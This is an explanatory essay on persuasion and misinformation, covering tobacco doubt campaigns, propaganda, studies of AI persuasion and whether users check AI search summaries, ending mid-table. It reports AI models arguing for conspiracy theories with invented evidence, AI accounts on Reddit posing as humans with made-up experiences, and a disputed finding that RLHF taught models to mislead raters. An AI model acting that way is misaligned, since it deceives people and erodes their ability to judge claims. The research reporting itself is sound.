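Contradictory stories can help the propagandists behind a firehose of propaganda, because different stories can win over different audiences and the propagandists can see which ones catch on. A listener who believes none of them may still conclude that nobody really knows what happened. RAND explains why this works using psychological research, which found, for example, that several sources persuade people more readily than one. This makes it plausible that the firehose persuades people, but it does not measure how many Russians or Ukrainians have been persuaded.

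### Repetition and invented crowds

Persuaders sometimes invent the sources people rely on. RAND describes Russian trolls and hackers running thousands of fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook and other sites. In 2014, propagandists used invented social media reports to spread panic about a chemical cloud in Louisiana. Posts from dozens of local people describing the same cloud would normally be good evidence for it, but if one office wrote them all, they are no better evidence than a single post. The office can easily create another account, whereas an honest source who wants another witness has to find somebody who saw the cloud.

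Repeating a claim takes even less effort, and it makes the claim seem truer to some people who know better. RAND cites Russia's early and repeated denials that it had run a doping programme at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, which confused some audiences despite credible findings that it had. Honest sources are at a disadvantage because they have little reason to repeat themselves. A newspaper reports the findings and moves on to other news, and a correction seldom attracts as much attention as the claim it corrects.

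### Paying for disagreement among experts

Huemer advises laypeople to suspend judgement when experts disagree, and Anderson advises them to wait for a consensus. Anyone who would benefit if the public suspended judgement therefore has a reason to make experts appear to disagree, as the American tobacco industry did for decades.

By the early 1950s researchers had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public relations executive John W. Hill convinced the heads of the largest tobacco companies that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which paid for research and drew attention to scientists who doubted the link. A 1969 document from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, reproduced in SourceWatch's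 *Smoking and Health Proposal*, states the aim: "Doubt is our product". In a 1972 memorandum, which SourceWatch quotes from a court opinion, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described its strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

Making experts appear divided is much easier than proving that cigarettes are safe. If 970 of 1,000 specialists accept that smoking causes cancer, a tobacco company only has to find a few of the other 30 who are willing to speak. A broadcaster who then invites one expert from each side shows viewers an even split. If the company can find such people whether or not smoking causes cancer, their existence is not evidence either way, but viewers who don't know how the dissenting expert was chosen will treat his doubts as evidence.

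The companies also tried to hide their part in it. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* describes how Philip Morris, worried about research on second-hand smoke, planned regional teams of "independent" experts under a coordinating scientist and American lawyers. A viewer who followed Goldman's advice to ask what an expert stood to gain might have found nothing. The facts came out mainly through lawsuits and whistleblowers. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* reports that a 1998 legal settlement closed three of the industry's research bodies, and that a 2006 verdict barred American companies from re-creating them. *Ten Years Ago, a Federal Judge Found Tobacco Companies Lied* (Lee, 2016) recalls that the judge in the 2006 case, more than fifty years after the committee began its work, ruled that the major companies had defrauded the public about the risks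 of smoking.

### True facts, carefully chosen

Much of the research that tobacco companies paid for was sound. Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, explains that the companies often wanted to draw attention to other causes of cancer, such as genes and indoor pollution. These causes are real but rare. A smoker who checked a report on indoor pollution would have found that it was true, and might have trusted its sponsors more. To see that it was misleading, he would have needed to compare it with what the companies left out, such as how many more people die from smoking.

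Persuaders can also select among genuine results on the same question. Suppose half of all laboratory mice develop tumours without exposure to a chemical, and exposure raises this to 60%. A company has 1,000 mice to test and publishes only the studies in which no more than half of the exposed mice develop tumours.

| How the company divides its mice | Chance that one study looks reassuring | Reassuring studies to publish, on average |
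|---|---|---|
| 10 studies of 100 mice | 3% | 0.3 |
| 100 studies of 10 mice | 37% | 37 |

The 37 papers contain nothing faked, and a fact-checker who went through them one at a time would confirm every number. The company deceived people by not publishing the other 63 studies. To expose this, somebody would have to find those studies or run independent ones, which would take closer to the thousand hours of a systematic review than to the day a professional spends checking a single claim.

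Levy describes models by O'Connor and Weatherall in which a propagandist promotes only well-conducted studies whose results happen to support a false view. Policymakers who listen to the propagandist can grow more confident of that view while scientists converge on the truth, even if the policymakers also hear from the scientists directly. The policymakers are misled because they treat the studies they hear about as a fair sample. If they knew how the propagandist chose those studies, they could discount them.

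### Explanations that feel complete

People also have to decide when to stop investigating. Nguyen suggests in *The seductions of clarity* that they often stop when a subject feels clear and continue when they feel confused. The feeling of clarity usually comes with understanding, which lets people see how a subject's parts fit together, sort new cases easily, come up with explanations and pass them on to others. The feeling is therefore a reasonable sign that a person has thought enough, but it can also occur without understanding.

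A persuader can therefore hide a theory's faults by making it feel clear, so that people stop examining it before they find them. Nguyen compares this to a Potemkin village, whose façades only have to be good enough to keep visitors from trying the doors. Persuaders can make a theory feel clear more easily than honest theorists can. An economist explaining unemployment has to deal with exceptions in the data, even if they make the theory harder to follow, while someone who blames unemployment entirely on a secret group can leave them out.

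Nguyen's main example is the late American radio host Rush Limbaugh. Nguyen relies on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of Limbaugh's audience. Limbaugh presented politics as a struggle between his side and an organised, malevolent opposition that controlled the media, the universities and science. A listener who accepted this could explain almost any event in seconds. He could also explain why outsiders disagreed, which gave him a reason to ignore them. Nguyen finds the same satisfaction in having a ready explanation among people who believe the Earth is flat. One of them, Mark Sargent, told CNN, "You feel like you've got a better handle on life and the universe."

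The same thing can happen without a persuader. Nguyen also discusses official scores and rankings, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which reduces the quality of life in a country to one number. Administrators may have good reasons to produce such numbers, but a reader who sees two countries ranked may feel no need to ask anything more.

Nguyen presents all this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. The evidence that people trust statements that are easy to process is much stronger than the evidence that they stop investigating when a whole theory feels clear. Clarity alone is also no reason for suspicion, since germ theory makes sense of a great many facts too. But germ theory predicts that surgeons who sterilise their instruments will lose fewer patients, and a different result would have been evidence against it. Limbaugh's theory can't be tested in this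 way because it treats every critic as part of the plot.

### How fake cues damage real ones

When persuaders fake a cue, they also make it less useful to everybody else. Levy calls this *epistemic pollution*. Drug companies once worked with the scientific publisher Elsevier to produce promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Elsevier's name made the contents look reliable. When the story came out, Elsevier, and to some extent academic journals generally, looked less reliable.

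The comparison with pollution is apt because most of the damage falls on people who did not cause it. Suppose that 80% of the papers in genuine journals hold up, compared with 30% of those in fake ones, and that a fifth of the journals a patient comes across are fake. If she can't tell them apart, she should expect only 70% of papers to hold up. If she needs to be 75% sure before changing her treatment, she will ignore sound research that she would have acted on had all the journals been genuine. The fake journals' publishers still collect their fees, and honest journals lose readers' trust through no fault of their own.

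Some imitations of expert bodies are very close. Opponents of climate science set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", whose reports copied the format and sections of those by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A small group of conservative doctors founded the American College of Pediatricians, and when it condemned gender reassignment surgery, many people thought it spoke for the profession. The field's main American body, the American Academy of Pediatrics, took a much more favourable view. Levy allows that some of those who build such institutions are sincere and do not mean to deceive anyone, but a layperson who confuses the names is still misled.

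Genuine universities also have a financial reason to exaggerate their staff's expertise. One in Malaysia urged its academics to cite one another to improve its figures. Levy therefore doesn't blame laypeople who trust science less after hearing about such practices.

He admits that he offers more argument than evidence about the effects. His best example is acid rain. In 1983 the soil scientist Edward Krug argued that natural processes were mostly responsible for acid soils. Other scientists soon refuted him, but opponents of regulation went on promoting his work in magazines and on television. In 1990 the American broadcaster NPR reported that scientists agreed the issue was complicated. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes admits in *Merchants of Doubt*, a book she later co-wrote about such campaigns, that she taught Krug's arguments to students in the early 1990s as one side of a debate.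 If a historian of science could not tell that his arguments had been refuted, most newspaper readers had little chance of knowing.

One case like this shows that pollution can mislead an expert, but not how often. Levy also cites a survey in which 58% of Republicans, but only 19% of Democrats, said American colleges and universities had a negative effect on the country. Fake journals and imitation institutes can hardly explain most of that gap, since members of both parties are exposed to them. Republicans may also distrust universities because so many academics are liberals, or because politicians they trust have told them to.

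### Are people really so easy to fool?

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, thinks accounts like these greatly exaggerate what persuaders can do. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that propagandists, advertisers and demagogues mostly fail to change people's minds. When they appear to succeed, they are usually telling people what they already believed or wanted to hear. He cites research on Nazi radio broadcasts, which increased hostility to Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism but seem to have backfired in places without one.

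Mercier also argues that many people who say they believe a false story do not act as if it were true. In 2016 a rumour spread that senior Democrats were abusing children in the basement of a pizza restaurant in Washington. One man went there with a gun to free the children. Others who claimed to believe the rumour left the restaurant a one-star review online, but people who think children are being abused do not usually respond that way. Levy's *It's Our Epistemic Environment, Not Our Attitude Toward Truth, That Matters* similarly holds that fewer people believe clearly false things than surveys and social media suggest.

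Elections provide the best evidence for Mercier's view, because researchers can choose at random which voters a campaign contacts. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments from the United States. Their best estimate was that leaflets, phone calls, visits and other campaign contact had no average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Some early contact did persuade people when researchers asked soon afterwards, but the effect had faded by election day. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political advertisements in 59 experiments and found that seeing one changed people's ratings of a candidate by only about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

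These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a skilled persuader can make people believe anything. They are weaker evidence about what happens when people hear from only one side. An American voter in a general election has already heard from both sides many times, and an experiment that adds one more leaflet can't measure the effect of all the earlier messages. Small effects can also matter. If an election would otherwise end 50.4% to 49.6%, the losing campaign would win if it persuaded one in 200 of all voters to switch from its opponent.

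More importantly, most voters in a general election already know which party they support. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns were more persuasive in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, and in votes on ballot measures, where the options have no party label. Similarly, psychologists who find large effects of repetition tend to use statements on which people have no firm opinion, such as claims about invented brands. The two bodies of research are consistent if people are hard to persuade on matters they have already decided and much easier to persuade on unfamiliar ones. In July 2014, few people had an opinion about who had shot down Flight 17.

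Mercier's point about beliefs with few personal consequences also implies that voters and people who share headlines have little reason to be vigilant, since they lose almost nothing by being wrong. Mercier could reply that such beliefs do little harm if nobody acts on them, but people do vote, and voting takes no more effort when the belief behind it is false. Vaccines are a harder case for both sides. Mercier thinks many people already dislike the idea of injecting a healthy child and look for stories to justify that dislike. If he is right, the stories do not create the reluctance, but they may still make it harder for a doctor to overcome.

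Vigilance does little to protect people from a persuader who wants to make them more distrustful. Mercier himself thinks people go wrong more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad. The tobacco companies could succeed without convincing anyone of anything new. Suppose a smoker in 1960 is 90% sure that cigarettes cause cancer, and would try to quit only if he were at least 70% sure. The industry has to lower his confidence by just over 20 points, and he would like to be persuaded. If he hears that scientists disagree and decides to wait until they settle the matter, he is being as cautious as Huemer would advise, but he keeps smoking.

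No experiment measured how many people kept smoking because of the industry's campaign, so the number is unknown. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* attributes significant delays in dealing with the harm to the companies' disinformation. Some smokers would have continued anyway, since nicotine is addictive and many people who know the harm still smoke today. But the field experiments on elections are a poor guide to how many, because they measure whether a few weeks of contact can move people from one candidate to another, while the tobacco companies had decades to persuade people to keep doing what they already did.

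## What changes when the persuader is an AI system?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT can talk to millions of people at once and answer each objection in seconds. A leaflet makes the same case to everyone and cannot respond to objections, while a canvasser can respond to only one person at a time, from memory. Such chatbots run on a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. The model can write a long, detailed case for a false conclusion about as easily as for a true one. Readers therefore can't rely on length and detail as signs that a conclusion is true, just as clients couldn't rely on the financial advisers' certificate once the exam answers were for sale.

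Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested what makes these conversations persuasive. They had 19 models talk with 76,977 people and argue for positions on 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The participants were British adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

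Talking to a model persuaded people more than reading what it wrote. A 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved people 6 or 7 points towards the position it argued for, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3 or 4 points further. About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

### Which instructions persuade best?

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Models told to supply facts and evidence did best, at 10.6 points. Two techniques that campaigners favour did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences.

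Tailoring arguments to each individual made AI systems only slightly more persuasive, although many people have feared that they would persuade this way. The researchers tested it by telling models what a person thought and why, and by training them on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than one.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI trained them differently after their initial training. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

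| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | 12.5 percentage points lower |
| Telling the model to supply information | +2.3 points | 16 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o |
| Sending whichever of 12 or more draft replies a second model expects to persuade best (open models) | +2.3 points | 2.2 percentage points lower |
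| Training the model to imitate successful conversations (open models) | No significant change | 4.9 percentage points higher |

An automated fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, still rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But the researchers estimate that a model with all the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points and make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation they studied.

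### How do AI systems compare with skilled human persuaders?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people. Three of its four experiments concerned ten British policy questions. The written conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was human.

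| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
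| AI systems | An instruction to supply information | About 13 points |

The best human persuaders in every group except the random laypeople could win up to £1,000. The tournament had started with 1,154 entrants, and every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters also chose the issues. Yet no human persuader in the first two experiments had an individual estimate above the AI average.

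In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, they increased donations by about 7p per person, while an AI system increased them by about 21p.

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. After using it, they trailed the AI by 4.1 points. They did better than they had before, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

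Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. The researchers then limited it to about the length and speed of the debaters, who had averaged 54 words and 95 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

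### Why do more claims persuade better?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's lead to *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. When the researchers slowed the AI down, people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood fell by about half as much.

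Claim density is probably only part of the explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54%, or 1.6 per conversation, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or the AI's long delays annoyed people. The limits on the AI changed the length and speed of its messages as well as the number of claims, so the experiment cannot separate these effects.

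It is also unclear why extra claims would help. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possibilities:

- Each claim may add a little evidence, so that people who hear more claims reasonably change their minds more.
- A persuader who makes many claims may be more likely to hit on the one that a particular listener finds convincing. Personalisation should then help, because it would let a model go straight to that claim, but in the 2025 study it helped very little. The models may not have known the right things about people, however.
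- The number of claims may itself be a cue to a strong case, as it seems to have been in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment with three or nine arguments.

The AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about an issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among people who knew more), which fits all three. A better test would add claims that only repeat earlier ones in other words. These contain no new evidence or arguments, so if they still persuaded people, people would probably be using the number of claims as a cue.

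### Can people tell which claims are false?

People in these experiments could hardly tell when a persuader made inaccurate claims. After each conversation, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between this rating and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly to persuasion. Mistakes by the automated fact-checker would weaken such correlations, but only very frequent mistakes could hide a strong one.

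The listener could not realistically have checked every claim. Professional fact-checkers are estimated to need at least 15 minutes per claim, so they would take more than nine hours to check the 37 claims from one 14-minute conversation. Ordinary readers using special tools took four minutes per verdict, and at that rate the job would still take about two and a half hours. The listener is in much the same position as a scientist facing a Gish gallop, but without the scientist's knowledge of the subject.

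None of this shows that lying helps a persuader. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. But the test of fabrication was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Most political questions also have true facts on both sides, so a persuader has less need to invent them than when arguing for a false conspiracy theory.

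### Persuading people into and out of conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI system then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. The researchers' instructions allowed the AI to lie, except where the table shows otherwise.

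| AI system arguing for the theory | Average change in belief (0–100 scale) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

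When GPT-4o argued against the theories, belief fell by 11 to 13 points in all three versions. So without the instruction to be accurate, it was about as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them. A person who found it convincing had learned almost nothing about whether the theory was true, like Alexander's reader with a ratio of 1. Participants who talked to the version without safeguards rated its arguments slightly stronger when it promoted a theory, and about equally unbiased either way. The truth had an advantage only in large changes of mind. Belief shifted by at least 40 points in 16% of the people GPT-4o argued out of a theory, but in only 7% of those it argued into one.

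Falsehoods do seem to help an AI persuade people of a false conclusion. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its effect by more than half, partly because in 15% of conversations it did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it. Where it did argue for the theory, its effect still fell by about a third. But GPT-4o could also persuade people with few falsehoods. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points. The AI could emphasise suggestive facts and leave out their context, as tobacco companies did with rarer causes of cancer.

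GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, so a developer can build a capable model that resists such requests. That resistance protects people only from persuaders who use that model. The three other leading models in the experiment complied in 88% to 97% of conversations.

Corrections worked well. One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. On average, such corrections left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But participants were corrected immediately and told that the AI had misled them, which a real deceiver would not do.

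People were also more careful about what they would say in public. Costello and colleagues asked some participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. The share willing to post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points after the AI argued for it. These were mock posts, however, and the study of Facebook links suggests that people are less careful when sharing takes one click.

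AI systems can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories so new that nobody has yet gathered much evidence against them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 in one experiment and 1,042 in the other, already held conspiratorial views about the event. A conversation with an AI system lowered their belief by about 7 points compared with a chat about something else, and by about 6 points compared with reading a list of the known facts.

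Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence than it had with older theories. It more often stressed how much was still unknown and asked people what would change their minds. This suggests that an AI system can persuade to some extent without many facts.

The evidence on lasting effects is mixed. When a second gunman threatened Trump two months later, people who had discussed the first attack with the AI were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. A similar follow-up after Kirk's murder found no effect on beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church, though people who had talked to the AI believed slightly less in conspiracy theories in general.

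### Does AI persuasion work outside experiments?

Most of these effects are much larger than those of American campaign leaflets and advertisements. Attention may explain much of the difference. A voter can throw a leaflet away, whereas participants in the 2026 experiments spent a quarter of an hour in a written discussion. They had volunteered for paid research, and people who would never choose such a conversation may respond differently. Pay does not fully explain participants' attention, though, since those in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but stayed for seven on average.

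The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, between five and ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The effects of early campaign contact that Kalla and Broockman studied faded too. A persuader might counter this by talking to people repeatedly or just before they vote, but the experiments did not test either approach.

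AI persuaders outside the laboratory can also pretend to be human. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, without telling the people the accounts argued with. Moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and Reddit banned the accounts after an outcry.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments these accounts posted. Another AI model labelled the comments, and human annotators checked samples of the labels. About 65% of the comments appealed to first-hand experience, which language models do not have. In 43%, the AI took on an identity, such as that of a professional or a trauma survivor. About 75% cited an outside source such as a law or a study, but only 4% claimed formal credentials.

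Personal testimony is normally a useful cue because an honest speaker must have lived through what they describe. A language model can invent the experience in seconds, and readers have almost no way to check a stranger's life story. Jaidka and Ahmed report that most human counter-arguments on the forum make no claim to authority, but that comparison comes from earlier studies rather than from the same discussions. They analyzed what the AI wrote but did not measure whether it changed anyone's mind. The AI's instructions also told it, at least in some cases, to disregard ethical concerns, so its comments better show what a determined persuader could produce than how chatbots usually behave.

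### What if the audience can pay to check?

Listeners in these experiments mostly had to judge claims by how they sounded. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) simulated an audience that can pay for checks, with AI systems playing both sides. A sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and wants to make a good impression. The receiver reads the sender's message, pays to check up to half of the facts, and estimates all of them. The sender is penalized heavily if a check exposes a lie.

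The researchers then changed the rules for one pair of models. When they removed the checks and made claims free, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing things and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under this rule and least accurate without checks. The sender thus resembled both the bicycle seller, who lies less when claims are easier to check, and Lukyanov and Safaryan's sender, who may publish less.

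Mahmud and colleagues conclude that models good at persuading tend to be poor at judging what others tell them. That held for four of their five models, but the fifth, GPT-4.1 mini, did badly at both. Five models are too few to establish a general rule.

Receivers could also waste money on checks, as the model Grok 4.1 Fast did, although it judged claims well. Mahmud and colleagues told it which facts the most successful receivers had tended to check and how much those receivers had spent. In the version with 24 facts, this cut its checking costs by 19% and improved its overall score by 6%. The simulation involved no people, and a human buyer would not know the penalties and probabilities as the models did, so it is better evidence of how persuaders may adapt to checking than of how often people would check.

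### Can training make an AI system misleading by accident?

In all of these studies, someone set out to persuade, but training might also make an AI system misleading when nobody wants it to be. Developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. If the raters cannot check the answers properly, RLHF may reward answers that only look right.

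Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, appeared to show this happening. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy but made their mistakes more convincing. On the passages, people accepted 65–70% of wrong answers after training, compared with 41–47% before. Some of the ratings used in training came from people with no time limit, so haste among those raters cannot fully explain the result.

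Later work has undermined the finding. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code. Among other problems, the software had cut short about 35% of the programming prompts, so the models sometimes received only part of the task. When Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran one of the experiments, training greatly improved the model's accuracy, and they found no evidence that it had learned to mislead.

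The 2024 experiments are therefore poor evidence that ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing. There is still reason to worry that it does, because raters can reward only what they are able to notice. The correction is consistent with that worry, since training worked much better once the models had the information they needed. But giving a rater the expertise to judge an answer may take years of training, which is harder than fixing a bug to restore missing text.

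## Do people check the answers that AI assistants give them?

Most people use AI assistants that haven't been told to change their minds, but they still have to decide whether to check the answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) compares 18 studies of people using AI systems that can make mistakes. It distinguishes scepticism (realising that an answer may be wrong), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Someone may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the mistake. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification directly, so browsing records are some of the best evidence of how often people check.

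### How often do people open the sources?

Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results, with links to the pages they cite. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Although 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources, people clicked a link in a summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one.

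The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers repeated each search a few weeks later to see which sources the summary cited, and recorded at most three of them. The difference between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that summaries discourage clicking, because summaries appear more often for questions and long searches, and people may click less after those searches anyway.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, solved the second problem with an experiment. They recruited Americans to install a browser extension that hid Google's AI summaries from 374 people and left them visible to 396 others. Over two weeks, on searches that would normally produce a summary, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for those who did not. People clicked on no outside websites in 72% of these searches when summaries were visible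 and 54% when they were hidden.

These figures show that summaries keep people away from sources, but they don't measure exactly how much checking the summaries prevent. Without a summary, someone may open a page to find an answer rather than to check one. Agarwal and Sen also did not separately count clicks on the summaries' own links.

People report checking much more often than Pew's figure suggests. Search Engine Journal's *What AI Overview Click Data Reveals About Consumer Search Behavior* describes a survey by the research firm GWI in which 50% of people who use AI search every day said they click through to cited sources, compared with 14% of those who use it least. Both results could be right, because someone who opens a source for 1% of summaries has about an even chance of opening at least one after seeing 70, and could then truthfully say that they click through.

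*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Among people who had found AI answers unreliable, irrelevant to where they lived or poorly evidenced, 91.5% said they verified answers, compared with 80.8% of other users. This suggests that people are more likely to check after a bad experience, but the survey counted anyone who reported verifying at all, so it does not show how many answers they checked. Checking can also be harder for people in Kenya and Nigeria than for an American at a desktop computer, because mobile data is expensive, connections fail and there are fewer local reference sources.

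### Do the cited pages support the answers?

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, did the checking that most users skip. They entered 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 summaries. An AI model then split the summaries into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages. It found no adequate support for 11.0% of the claims, or about one in nine:

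- The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims.
- They contradicted 2.7%. One summary said the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, for example, but a cited page said it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- They disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

The average summary made about 13 claims, more than one of them unsupported. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked. However, the researchers could not read sources on sites such as YouTube and Facebook, which may have supported some of the claims judged unsupported. A claim may also be true even if the sources don't support it, or false because the sources are wrong.

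Summaries of health information seem to be worse. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They estimate the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One summary told a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

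The two studies used different software and different rules for what counts as support, which may explain part of the gap between 89% and 57%. The questions also differed. About half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sport, and most were only a few words long. The health questions averaged 44 words and often described a person's circumstances, so a summary that answers one may have to combine several pages or include information they don't contain.

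Agnoli and colleagues also used an AI model to grade the summaries against criteria that physicians had written for each question. Summaries whose statements had more support were no more accurate. Errors in the automated checks may have hidden a weak relationship, but there is also little reason to expect a strong one, because a summary can faithfully repeat a page that is wrong or give correct advice that its sources don't mention. Readers who open a citation can therefore check mainly whether the assistant reported the source correctly. They have to look further to find out whether the source is right.

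### What happens when the answer is wrong?

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested what people do with wrong answers from AI. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could always decline to answer, and some could also get advice from an AI model chosen because it almost always got these questions wrong.

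In some conditions, people earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". In the first four experiments, people chose whether to ask the AI, while in the fifth (Study 4), its advice appeared automatically.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | Not given | Not given |
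| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | Not given | Not given |
| Study 2, no payments | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payments | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payments | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payments | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payments | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payments | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

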